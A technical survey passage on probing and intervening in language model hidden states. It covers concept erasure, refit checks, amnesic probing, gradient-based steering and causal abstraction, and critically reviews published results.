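One weighted sum of these coordinates gives the size of the number, and ten together give its last digit. But for numbers from 0 to 99, no single weighted sum separates even from odd, because even and odd numbers alternate along the curve.

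A curve through a few known points may also suggest values that the model does not represent. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved the hidden state steadily around the weekday circle at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B. The model's predictions barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days, as one would expect of seven separate states. Engels and colleagues had found that the time of day shifts a day's representation towards that of a neighbouring day, which suggested a continuous circle. Gupta and colleagues also found such shifts, but of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

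Moving the state along the circle also had almost no effect when the model predicted an hour, but moving it along a direction outside the circle's plane shifted the prediction by one or two hours. For the day of the week, seven classes are therefore a better target than an angle, because a probe that outputs an angle would give readings between Tuesday and Wednesday that correspond to nothing in the model.

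The clearest example of a truly non-linear representation comes from small recurrent networks. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) trained networks to memorise a sequence of tokens and repeat it. The smallest networks, with hidden states of 48 or 64 numbers, distinguished the tokens at different positions by magnitude instead of direction, which the paper compares to the layers of an onion.

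A one-number version shows the difficulty. Let two tokens t₁ and t₂ each be +1 or −1, and let the network store

s = t₁ + 0.1t₂

The four possible values are 1.1, 0.9, −0.9 and −1.1. A threshold at 0 is enough to read t₁. But t₂ is +1 at 1.1 and −0.9, and −1 at 0.9 and −1.1, so no single threshold can read it. To read t₂, a probe must first compute t₁ and subtract it. A single threshold can't detect whether the tokens agree either, because they agree at the two outer values and differ at the two inner ones.

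The larger networks, whose hidden states had 128 to 1,024 numbers, stored the tokens in separate linear subspaces, although their states were also compatible with the onion mechanism. A shortage of space may therefore lead a network to use onion codes. Language models have much wider hidden states but also far more to store, so the result does not settle whether they use onion codes.

### Cases where an MLP adds almost nothing

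Jiang compared linear probes with MLPs of 256 hidden units on small four-layer models, in a paper mainly about refitting probes after an ablation. The tasks were parity (whether the number of 1s so far is odd) and the nesting depth of brackets. Half of the models were transformers and half were Mamba models, which update a running state instead of using attention. At the layers where Jiang located each property, the MLP scored at most 0.75 percentage points higher than the linear probe.

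That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the linear probes were already right at least 99.2% of the time, which left little room for improvement. Jiang had also picked these layers because linear probes could read them well. The largest gain cut the error from 0.79% to 0.04%, removing nearly all of it. At the first layer of the Mamba model on the bracket task, the MLP added 6.05 points. Jiang takes this as a sign that the code there is partly non-linear and that deeper layers make it linear. But the MLP probe could equally be computing the model's next step early, as in the addition example.

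Theory gives reasons to expect linear codes in some parts of a model. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that transformers pass information through linear maps, such as the unembedding and the part of an attention head that copies information. A feature that a model reads through such a map must lie in a subspace that stays the same across contexts. The theorem covers only features that a linear map can recover, which makes it less surprising than it may seem. It is useful because it identifies the parts of the model that read features through linear maps.

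To test the idea, they trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the usual linear output step. In runs where the model did not arrange the numbers in a circle, the MLP output was right about 95% of the time. A linear probe on the same hidden states was right about 20% of the time, still well above the roughly 1% expected by chance. In runs where the circle did form, the linear probe also worked well. A non-linear output step therefore lets the model use a non-linear code but does not require it to.

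The experiment changed only the output step, so it mainly explains why the answer is linearly readable just before the output. Intermediate layers feed into MLPs and into the step that determines where heads attend. Saurez and colleagues say that features used in that step may not follow their rule. A non-linear probe is therefore most worth trying in the middle of the network.

### Probes that read several layers

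Each probe so far reads a single layer, but different parts of a property may be readable at different layers. There are three main ways to combine layers.

Averaging the hidden states keeps the probe small, at 4,097 parameters for a width of 4,096, but this method fails if the property's direction changes between layers. In the worst case, the direction reverses and the average cancels it out. Averaging the *scores* of separately trained probes avoids this.

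Concatenation joins the hidden states into one long vector. For 32 layers, a linear probe needs 131,073 parameters. Because each hidden state is the previous one plus what a layer added, the probe can subtract neighbouring states to read a single layer's contribution. But because the probe is still linear, if *p* is readable only at layer 3 and *q* only at layer 7, it cannot detect whether they agree, but an MLP on the joined vector can.

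A learned reader can rely on different layers for different inputs. It can be an attention probe that attends over layers instead of tokens, or an entire language model, such as an activation oracle. An activation oracle is trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's hidden states, such as "Is this text written in English?" The usual version receives hidden states from one layer at a time, while a multi-layer activation oracle receives them from several layers at once, as a longer sequence of vectors inserted at placeholder tokens in its prompt.

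In preliminary tests with Qwen3-4B, multi-layer oracles did better than the single-layer version on seven kinds of yes-or-no question that had not appeared in their training. Using three layers raised accuracy by up to 7 percentage points, to about 72%, and using six raised it by up to 11, to 76.4%. Accuracy differed little on the kinds of question they had been trained on. The biggest gains were in identifying the language of a text and telling singular from plural, where accuracy rose from around 60% to 80–90%.

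These gains do not show that the oracle combines information from different layers. A single well-chosen early layer might do as well, because language and number are simple properties that may be most readable in early layers, but the tests did not include that comparison. Some of the 11-point gain also came from sampling more token positions during training, since using six layers without the extra samples gained about 9 points. The answers were also fragile, and removing a final punctuation mark could reverse one.

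Reading many layers also makes it harder to say what information is available to the original model at any point. At layer 20, a model can use information from its layer 5 hidden state only if that information remains in the residual stream or arrives from other tokens. A multi-layer probe can also read information that the model has since overwritten. An activation oracle can draw on its own language ability as well, and it is trained partly to recover the surrounding text from hidden states. It may therefore reconstruct the text and answer the question from that, much like the overpowered Othello probe that Nanda imagined. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) raise a similar worry about matching networks to algorithms in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. If the mapping is too loose, it may support too many claims about what a network represents.

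## Testing whether the model uses what a probe reads

Researchers usually test whether a model uses a property by deleting the direction that a linear probe found for it. If w is that direction, scaled to length 1, they replace each hidden state h at the layer with

h′ = h − (h · w)w

and let the run continue. The old probe now gives the same score for every input. If the model does much worse at its task, they conclude that it used the property. If it does about as well as before, they conclude that it did not.

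Both conclusions assume that the deletion removed the property from the hidden states. The refit check tests this assumption by training a fresh probe on the altered states. When Jiang ran this check on small models, the property was nearly always still there.

### What survives when one direction is gone

Besides the parity and bracket tasks from the previous section, Jiang used a permutation task, in which each token swapped or rotated three objects and the model had to report which of the six possible orders they were now in. In all three tasks, the model updated its answer after every token. Jiang did four training runs per task for each of five kinds of four-layer model: a transformer, Mamba, its successor Mamba-2 and two older recurrent designs.

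In 58 of the 60 trained models, a fresh probe trained after the deletion came within 0.02 of the original probe's accuracy. At layer 0 of the transformer on the bracket task, both probes reached 1.000. At layer 3 of Mamba on the parity task, accuracy went from 0.987 to 0.988. A probe for K classes separates them along K − 1 directions, and deleting all of those did not remove the property either.

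The models' own answers reacted very differently from task to task. Deleting one direction cost them nearly a third of their accuracy on brackets, but at most 4.9% on parity and permutations. By the usual reasoning, the models use bracket depth but not parity, which makes no sense because parity is the very answer they have to give. (An appendix lists larger drops on parity, 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, so the size of this contrast is uncertain.)

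Jiang uses a toy example to explain why the property survives. Suppose the hidden state holds a yes-or-no property y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads only the first copy. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read the remaining copy perfectly. The model fails if later layers rely on the deleted copy and is unaffected if they rely on the other one. Either way, the researcher doesn't learn what the model would do without y.

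The example only works if the probe gives one copy no weight. A probe trained with a penalty on large weights, as Jiang's were, would weight two identical copies equally, and deleting the direction (1, 1) would remove both. But in real hidden states, some copies are noisier than others. The best weights for reading a property then point in a somewhat different direction from the change the property makes to the hidden state, so deleting the probe's direction leaves part of that change in place.

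### Deleting directions until linear probes fail

A more thorough method is repeated projection, also called iterative nullspace projection (INLP).

1. Train a linear probe on the hidden states at one layer and project out its direction.
2. Train a fresh probe on what remains, project out its direction too, and repeat until a fresh probe does no better than chance.
3. Run the model with all these directions deleted at that layer and measure its accuracy on the task.
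4. Do the same with an equal number of random directions, because deleting many directions does damage whatever they encode.

Jiang reports the damage as a share of the accuracy the model had above chance:

relative drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

The table gives averages over four training runs. Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M are pretrained language models that Jiang fine-tuned on the tasks, and the others are the small four-layer models. Chance is 0.50 for parity, 0.17 for permutations and 0.09 for brackets.

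| Task and model | Layer | Directions deleted | Fresh probe's accuracy | Relative drop | Drop with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | 3 | 96 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Parity, Mamba | 3 | 72 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Permutations, Mamba | 3 | 97 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Brackets, transformer | 0 | 100 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Parity, Pythia-160M | 9–11 | 140 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
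| Parity, Mamba-130M | 22–23 | 255 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Brackets, Pythia-160M | 6–10 | 256 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.42 |

On parity, erasure removed 0.71 of Pythia-160M's accuracy above chance and 0.89 of Mamba-130M's, while erasing random subspaces of the same size removed less than 0.03. Jiang concludes that the models depend on representations that seemed unimportant when only a single direction was deleted.

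The parity and permutation results are less informative than they seem from these numbers. In the small models, the erased layer was almost always the last one, followed only by a rescaling step and the output step, and the erased property was the answer itself. If no linear probe can read the answer at that layer, a linear output step can hardly produce it, so the model is almost certain to fail. The results show that repeated projection erases the property and that deleting one direction does not, but they reveal little about how the model reached its answer.

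The bracket task is a better test because the erased layers have other layers above them. The hidden states in those models have only 128 dimensions, so deleting 100 directions removes most of the hidden state and does great damage even when the directions are random. Deleting only 32 directions caused a drop of 0.83 for the transformer, 0.56 for Mamba and 0.67 for Mamba-2, while deleting random directions caused a drop of at most 0.04. This is good evidence that later layers use the information in those directions.

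One parity run of the small Mamba model was an exception. After 23 deletions, a newly trained probe scored 0.514, close to chance, yet the model still solved the task. The rescaling step might have turned a non-linear trace of the answer into a linear one. But this happened in only one run, at the last layer, so a faulty measurement is at least as likely.

Erasure was also incomplete in most of the pretrained models. Only 4 of their 16 runs reached chance before Jiang's limit of 256 directions, so losing the property entirely may hurt the models more than the table shows. Results varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of 0.35 for Pythia-160M and 0.19 for Mamba-130M on parity. Repeated projection removes only what linear probes can read, so a non-linear encoding would remain.

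### Where reading is easiest and where deletion hurts most

Jiang also deleted the probe's single direction at every layer of the pretrained models. On the bracket task, the deletion did the most damage at a different layer from the one where the probe was most accurate. Layers are numbered from 0, and the drops are percentages of the accuracy above chance.

| Model | Layer with the best probe | Drop there | Layer with the largest drop | Drop there |
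|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (12 layers) | 11 | 18.6 | 7 | 30.2 |
| Pythia-410M (24 layers) | 22 | 3.8 | 9 | 21.2 |
| Mamba-130M (24 layers) | 23 | 0.7 | 19 | 46.3 |

Between layers 19 and 23 of Mamba-130M (last row), the probe improved to 99.0% while the damage from deleting its direction fell almost to zero. A researcher who tested only the layer with the best probe would have concluded that the model does not use bracket depth.

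The distance between the two peaks is less certain. Probes performed near their maximum over many layers, so tiny differences determined which layer counted as best. Jiang recommends choosing the earliest layer within half a percentage point of the maximum. By that rule, the readable layer fell between 6 and 10 in Pythia-160M, a range that includes the damage peak at 7, and between 20 and 23 in Mamba-130M, just above the peak at 19. On the other two tasks, both peaks in Pythia-160M were at the last layer. Also, because the sweep relies on single-direction deletion, it measures how much losing one direction harms the model's performance, which may differ from how much the model relies on the property.

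A drop near zero can also be an artefact of rescaling. Before training a probe, researchers often rescale each coordinate of the hidden state to the same spread. Converting the probe's direction back to the original coordinates gives large weights to coordinates that hardly vary, so deleting that direction has almost no effect. This happened with parity in Mamba-130M, where the drop was 0.02% after deleting the direction but 89% after full erasure.

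A similar problem arises when the probe reads one vector and the ablation edits another. The standard Mamba software returns the residual stream separately from the current layer's output, which has not yet been added to it. A probe trained on the stream alone therefore reads one layer too early, while the ablation changes the stream after the addition. The two vectors differed by 31% of their length in the middle of the network and by over 90% at either end.

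### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced the idea of erasing a property by repeated projection and then observing how the model behaves. They erased grammatical properties from the final hidden states of BERT, an early transformer trained to fill in missing words, and measured how often it still predicted the right word. In this first experiment, the word was visible in the input, so BERT only had to reproduce it.

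| Property | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of always guessing the commonest label | Directions deleted | Word accuracy before | After erasure | After random deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
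| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The probe could detect where phrases end, but BERT's word predictions at this point did not depend on that information. They did depend on part of speech. The last row shows why the random control is essential. Erasing grammatical relations removed almost all of the 768 dimensions in BERT's hidden states, and deleting random directions did nearly as much damage.

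Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of erasure (0.085). But six properties are too few to estimate a correlation well, and the number of deleted directions varied greatly between them. The result for phrase ends is a clearer counterexample to the idea that a model must use any property a probe can read.

A second control checks whether the erasure also removed other information. Elazar and colleagues gave each label its own short vector, attached the correct vector to every erased hidden state and retrained the output step. For part of speech, word accuracy rose to 97.3%, so the loss of the label was enough to explain the earlier drop in accuracy. For grammatical relations, it rose only to 73.8%, which suggests that the erasure had removed much other information.

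When the word was hidden and BERT had to infer it from context, erasing part-of-speech information lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%. Accuracy fell most on function words, from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions and from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners such as "the". On nouns, it fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%. After the erasure, BERT often put a noun or a verb where a function word belonged, for example "rotate" instead of "and".

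### Later layers can make a property readable again

Elazar and colleagues also erased part of speech at one layer and trained probes on the layers above it. When the words were visible, erasure in one of the first seven layers lowered the later probes' scores by only 6 to 13 percentage points, while erasure higher up lowered them by 17 to 46. When the words were hidden, early erasure lowered scores more than later erasure did. After erasure at layer 2, no later probe scored above 42.1%.

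Later layers can recover an erased property in several ways. The hidden state still identifies the word, so if the word is "the", a layer can recompute that it is a determiner. The erasure also leaves non-linear traces of the property, which an MLP can turn into linear ones. In this experiment, the erasure left BERT's special marker tokens unedited, and attention can copy information from them.

Finding no effect at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use the property. To remove the property from the input to all later layers, a researcher has to erase it at that layer and at every layer above. Because earlier edits change what the higher layers compute, the researcher has to fit the erasers from the lowest layer up, each on hidden states from a run in which the lower erasers are already active. The researcher then trains a new probe at each layer to check whether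 the erasure worked.

Erasing a property at many layers is a large intervention, so the control needs random deletions of the same size at the same layers, and performance on tasks that do not involve the property should not drop. The result is also less specific, because it shows whether the upper part of the model depends on the property but not which layer uses it.

Repeated projection at every layer would require training hundreds of probes. *LEACE* (2023) avoids this with a formula that gives the linear eraser directly. It also mentions an older approach, in which researchers trained a network to produce hidden states from which an adversarial classifier could not recover the target information. New classifiers could often recover the supposedly removed information, so that method failed what amounts to a refit check.

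### Why non-linear traces are hard to erase

Linear erasure misses whether the two signs in the example, *p* and *q*, agree. Logistic regression cannot detect this property, so repeated projection stops before deleting anything, and the model continues to use it.

Deleting *p* would prevent any probe from detecting the agreement, because *q* alone carries no information about it. But the model may need *p* for something else.

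Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, tried to erase non-linear traces more precisely. They started from a method that trains an eraser and a linear classifier against each other. The eraser deletes a direction, and the classifier predicts the property from what is left. They then replaced the hidden state with a much longer list of features defined by a kernel, such as all products of two coordinates. Deleting one direction in this larger space can remove a non-linear pattern from the original space. Finally, they trained an MLP to convert the result back into an ordinary hidden-state vector.

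In tests on gender in word vectors and BERT representations, a classifier with a kernel could still identify gender with over 99% accuracy after linear erasure. Kernel erasure stopped classifiers that used the same kernel, but classifiers with other kernels recovered the information.

Protection against one kind of probe need not transfer to another. For example, let a hidden state be a single number s. In class A, s is +1.58 or −1.58, equally often. In class B, it is +1, −1, +2 or −2, equally often. In both classes, the average of s is 0 and the average of s² is 2.5, so logistic regression on s and s² learns nothing. But a probe that can detect values near +1.58 or −1.58 separates the classes perfectly. To stop every probe, an eraser has to make the classes' whole distributions match, not just a few averages.

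*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) looks for a linear projection that makes the classes' distributions similar. It criticises earlier non-linear methods for using invertible functions, which by definition lose no information, and describes the general problem of non-linear erasure as still largely open. A refit check after a supposed non-linear erasure should therefore use several kinds of probe, including at least one that the eraser was not trained against.

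### Moving a hidden state through a non-linear probe

Researchers can also edit the hidden state so that the probe reads a different value of the property, then check whether the model's output changes to match. A linear probe gives them one direction to move the hidden state in, but with a non-linear probe the best direction depends on the hidden state, so they follow the probe's gradient.

1. Train a non-linear probe on hidden states at one layer and freeze it.
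2. Run the model on a prompt up to that layer and choose the value that the probe should report.
3. Calculate the probe's loss for that value, such as −log(probability of the chosen value), and its gradient with respect to the hidden state.
4. Move the hidden state a small step against the gradient.
5. If the state has moved further from its starting point than a set limit, bring it back to the limit. Repeat steps 3 to 5 as needed.
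6. Let the model continue from the edited state and record its output.

Suppose the probe's score is *pq*, and the researcher wants *p* and *q* to have the same sign. The gradient of *pq* is (*q*, *p*). If each step is half as long as the gradient, the state moves from (1, −0.8) to (0.6, −0.3), then to (0.45, 0), and then to (0.45, 0.225), where the signs agree. This edit raises *q*, but the same method would lower *q* if it started from (−1, 0.8), and no single steering vector could do both.

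The limit matters because a non-linear probe's score may change for reasons unrelated to the property when its input is far from its training data. The Othello board edits in the previous section used the same basic procedure, and the model's moves confirmed that those edits changed something the model used.

### How complete and how selective the edits are

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) proposed two scores for such edits. Completeness measures whether the edit changed the target property as intended, and selectivity measures whether it left other properties alone. The researchers computed both scores using validation probes, which they trained separately on other data.

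If the aim is to change a property to a new value,

completeness = 1 − distance(validation probe's probabilities, certainty of the new value)

The distance runs from 0 to 1. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If the probe gives the new value a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. If the aim is to remove a property with k values, the goal is equal probabilities:

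completeness = 1 − k/(k − 1) × distance(validation probe's probabilities, equal probabilities)

Selectivity is 1 minus the ratio of the change in the validation probe's probabilities for another property to the largest possible change. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, 2CS/(C + S), so it is low if either score is low.

The test used BERT and sentences such as "The boy with the keys … the door", where BERT has to choose "locks" over "lock". The methods targeted the number of the subject, "boy", and were supposed to leave alone the number of the noun just before the verb, "keys". These are the results at the last layer, with each method at its most reliable strength.

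| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear, new value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Gradient through an MLP, new value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Gradient through an MLP, new value | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Gradient through an MLP, new value | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear, removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear, removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

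AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP but pushes the hidden state to the other side of their boundaries. The three gradient methods choose their steps differently, but all keep every coordinate within a fixed distance of its original value. In this table that distance is 0.112, and changing all 768 coordinates by that much moves the hidden state a total distance of 3.1.

The gradient methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode number less linearly in its earlier layers. Their suggestion fits the theoretical reasons to expect linear codes just before the output, but the evidence for it is indirect. They tested how the edits affected BERT's choice of verb only at the last layer. In the earlier layers, they used only probes to confirm that the edits had worked, and edits designed to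 change one MLP's answer may also change the answer of another MLP trained on similar data. Linear validation probes ranked the methods in the same order, which makes this less of a concern.

The low completeness of the removal methods does not prove that the information was still there. Suppose that after an erasure the validation probe assigns 90% probability to "singular" for half of the sentences and 90% to "plural" for the rest, regardless of the subject's actual number. Its predictions then carry no information about number, yet completeness is only 0.2. Canby and colleagues themselves make a related point: no real sentence has a subject without a number, so the probes were never trained on hidden states like the ones that removal produces.

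Completeness uses a validation probe trained on unaltered states to test whether an edited state looks like one with the intended value, while the refit check uses a fresh probe trained on the edited states to test whether the original value can still be recovered. The refit check is suitable for edits that remove a value but not for edits that swap two values, because after a perfect swap a fresh probe could recover every original label by reversing the new one.

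### K-Steering

Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, used gradients through an MLP to give a model's responses several attributes at once. Their method, K-Steering, trains a single MLP to recognise all the attributes in the hidden states, then minimises

loss = (average score of attributes to avoid) − (average score of attributes to add)

by moving the hidden states against its gradient. The usual linear alternative takes the difference between the average hidden states with and without each attribute, and averages these vectors when it needs several attributes.

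They used questions that a model could answer in six conversational tones and measured how much each method raised the probability that a separate classifier at the last layer assigned to the chosen tones. Each cell gives the result for the linear method first and K-Steering second.

| Tones added | OLMo-2-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11, 0.37 | 0.12, 0.17 | 0.24, 0.46 |
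| 2 | 0.13, 0.21 | 0.12, 0.17 | 0.12, 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.04, 0.09 | 0.00, 0.07 | 0.03, 0.07 |

K-Steering beat the linear method in eight of the nine comparisons. It did worse with two tones in Mistral-7B, although the paper says that it did better everywhere. It also did better on a second dataset of ten debating styles, but the two models tested there have identical K-Steering scores in all three rows, which may be a copying error.

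The measure is also biased towards K-Steering, because the classifier used to score the results has the same design as the one used to produce the edits. When Oozeer and colleagues used a language model to score the written responses, K-Steering scored higher in 10 of 15 cases, several of them by only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the methods were equally good, K-Steering would win at least 10 of 15 about 15% of the time. The researchers had also picked the cases with the largest gaps in the classifier's scores. When they steered all layers instead of one, there was no clear winner.

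The best step size varied greatly with depth: it was 0.7 with the classifier at layer 4 and 25.0 at layer 27. Hidden states usually grow as layers add to them, so a later layer probably needs a larger push for the same effect. A single step size for all layers would be too small to show an effect at some and large enough to make the text incoherent at others. Several small steps generally worked better than one step because the gradient changes as the state moves, but repeated large steps soon ruined the text.

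In 2026, *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* reported that a non-linear intervention controlled a model's refusals more precisely than linear ones did.

### Near-perfect probes without a selective effect

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* shows how far readability and causal effect can diverge. It tests whether models trained on images use vision-related directions when they reason about space in text. For each model, the researchers took the difference between the average hidden state or embedding for text and the average for images. They removed that direction while the model followed written instructions for moving through a grid, and compared the damage with the effect of the same removal on logical expressions.

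In Chameleon-7B, deleting the direction at layer 5 lowered accuracy on the grid task by 27.6 percentage points and raised it on the logic task by 5.6. The same deletion at layer 20 had no effect. Yet a full probe scored 1.000 at telling the two tasks apart at all 32 layers. The researchers attribute this score to vocabulary. One task is full of words like "left" and "forward", and the other of words like "True" and "and", so a probe can distinguish the tasks at any layer that preserves the words.

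BAGEL has one processing path for understanding images and another for generating them. In the understanding path, the full probe scored at least 0.999 at every layer, and a probe restricted to the text-image direction scored 0.73, well above probes restricted to random directions. Deleting that direction did not selectively affect spatial tasks. Deleting 16 directions lowered scores by 32.3 points on logic tasks and 19.7 points on spatial tasks, so the damage was general. In the generation path, however, removing one direction mainly hurt spatial reasoning.

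A direction can also have a strong causal effect but low probe accuracy. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the direction with the strong causal effect separated the two tasks with only 54.0% accuracy, compared with an average of 82.5% for random directions, so choosing a direction by probe accuracy would have ruled it out.

To remove the vocabulary problem, the researchers also probed the grid task alone, asking whether the route ended ahead of or behind the start. Full probes were right 82.5% to 90.4% of the time across ten model configurations, compared with 67% for always guessing the more common answer. The probe on Emu3 was right 90.4% of the time, but the model itself answered only 12% to 18% of the questions correctly. The researchers conclude that Emu3 has the information but fails to use it. This is doubtful because the questions have yes-or-no answers, so a score far below 50% suggests invalid or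 systematically reversed answers. Also, in eight of the ten configurations, the probe worked best at the lowest layer, where it may only have picked up how often each direction word occurred.

Within a single probe, too, the parts with the largest weights may not be the ones that matter to the model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke down the direction of a linear truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into sparse-autoencoder features. The model had instructions to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and separately by how strongly a small change in each would affect the model's answer. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

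Ablating features that appeared on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were ablated. Ablating features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. But ablating the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading more, by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared features.

Some of this contrast arises because the researchers chose the shared features partly for their expected effect on the answer. The gap was also smaller, at 12.2% against 8.5%, when they ranked the features on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. Alignment also doesn't reflect how active a feature is, and a feature that aligns with the probe but is inactive on these prompts contributes nothing to the probe's score. When Tiwari and colleagues took activity into account, the 16 features that contributed most to the score flipped 17.6%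 of the answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 best aligned.

A probe may also correctly detect a property that affects something other than the behaviour under study. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) examines models that write out their reasoning before they answer. A candidate answer can be decoded from their hidden states while they reason. The researchers first tried to steer these states with gradients, but the set-up failed a check they had specified in advance, so they drew no conclusion from it.

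They then replaced the state with one from a passage about a different candidate. This often changed which candidate the model mentioned next, but it changed the final answer in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% when they replaced nothing. The probe seems to have mostly read which candidate the model would mention next. The swap was exploratory, and the researchers had not decided beforehand how small an effect would count as none, so the final answer may still depend on these states to some extent.

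## When a flexible method finds a mechanism the model does not use

The tests in the previous section check whether a model uses a single property, while causal abstraction tests whether it implements a whole algorithm. A network counts as implementing an algorithm if changing its hidden states has the same effects as changing the matching variables in the algorithm. To make this comparison, researchers need a map between hidden states and variables, which they usually learn from data. If the map is flexible enough, a network can count as implementing the algorithm even when it works in a completely different way.

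### Interchange interventions on a small algorithm

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the idea with an algorithm that has four inputs, each 0 or 1:

B1 = 1 if A1 = A2, otherwise 0

B2 = 1 if A3 = A4, otherwise 0

C = 1 if B1 = B2, otherwise 0

An interchange intervention runs the algorithm on one input, the base, but sets one variable to the value it has on another input, the source. On the base (1, 1, 0, 1), B1 is 1, B2 is 0 and the output C is 0. On the source (0, 1, 0, 0), B1 is 0. Setting B1 to 0 in the base run makes it equal to B2, so C changes to 1.

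In a network, the same operation is patching, and the algorithm predicts what the patched network should output. The first layer of their example network has four neurons:

h1 = ReLU(A1 − A2), h2 = ReLU(A2 − A1), h3 = ReLU(A3 − A4), h4 = ReLU(A4 − A3)

Later layers check whether h1 + h2 equals h3 + h4. B1 corresponds to the first two neurons together, which are equal only when A1 = A2. Patching both from the source into the base changes the output to 1, as predicted.

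Patching h1 alone can give the wrong output. Suppose A1 and A2 are 1 and 0 in the base, and 0 and 1 in the source. B1 is 0 in both, so the output should stay the same. But patching only h1 sets both neurons to 0, which corresponds to B1 = 1, and the output flips. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network only if patching the right set of neurons gives the output the algorithm predicts for every base and source.

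### Distributed alignment search

Real networks rarely have neurons that represent only one variable. Distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore learns an alignment map, a reversible function that converts hidden states to new coordinates.

1. Choose a layer, a token and the number of coordinates that each variable gets.
2. Encode the hidden states of the base and the source with the map.
3. Replace the variable's coordinates in the base with those of the source.
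4. Decode the result with the inverse map and let the network continue from there.
5. Adjust the map by gradient descent so that the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction more often. The network's own weights stay fixed.

The score is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of held-out interventions in which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

In the original method, the map is a rotation. Swapping one rotated coordinate moves the hidden state along a single direction v of length 1:

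new h = h_base + (v · (h_source − h_base)) v

A non-linear map uses the same steps but replaces the rotation with a reversible neural network. Each block of such a network splits the hidden state into two halves, x and y, and computes

x′ = x + F(y), then y′ = y + G(x′)

F and G can be arbitrary networks, because subtracting the same terms in reverse order always recovers x and y. Stacking more blocks makes the map more flexible.

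Some variables need this flexibility. In the earlier toy example with two signs, *p* and *q*, a non-linear map can encode the hidden state as (*pq*, *q*), where the first coordinate is +1 when the signs agree and −1 when they differ. This map sends the base (+1, +1) to itself and the source (+1, −1) to (−1, −1). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (−1, +1), which decodes to *p* = −1 and *q* = +1, so the signs now differ, as they do in the source. With a rotation instead of a non-linear map, swapping a single coordinate cannot do this for every pair of inputs.

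### The non-linear representation dilemma

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that an unrestricted map can match any network that solves a task with any algorithm that solves it. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- Different inputs lead to different hidden states at every layer.
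- At every layer, some hidden state produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interventions that use only values produced by actual inputs or by other such interventions. The second assumption holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. The third may fail in some networks, but Sutter and colleagues consider it realistic for language models.

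The proof works because each hidden state identifies the input. A map can therefore put the value of the algorithm's variable in one coordinate and a record of the input in the others. After a swap, the code combines the source's value with the base's record. If no real input has this code, the definition doesn't constrain which hidden state it decodes to, so the map can decode it to one that makes the network output the algorithm's answer. There are always enough such states to keep the map reversible. The map then computes the algorithm's answer, and the network only outputs it.

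Philosophers faced a similar problem much earlier. Geiger and colleagues recount that, under early theories, a physical system implemented a computation if some mapping matched its changes of state to the computation's steps. Triviality arguments convinced many philosophers that this condition was too permissive.

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists. The map need not be smooth, learnable or valid for new inputs, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as a form of extreme overfitting. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the problem arises in practice.

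### Perfect scores on models that cannot do the task

Their first experiment used a small network trained on a version of the equality task above, with lists of four numbers as inputs instead of single digits. With a linear map, the IIA for both equality variables was much lower at the third layer than at the first, which could suggest that the variables are mainly in the early layers. With a reversible network as the map, the IIA was close to perfect at every layer. But the most complex map also scored over 80% on a network with random weights, compared with about 50% for guessing.

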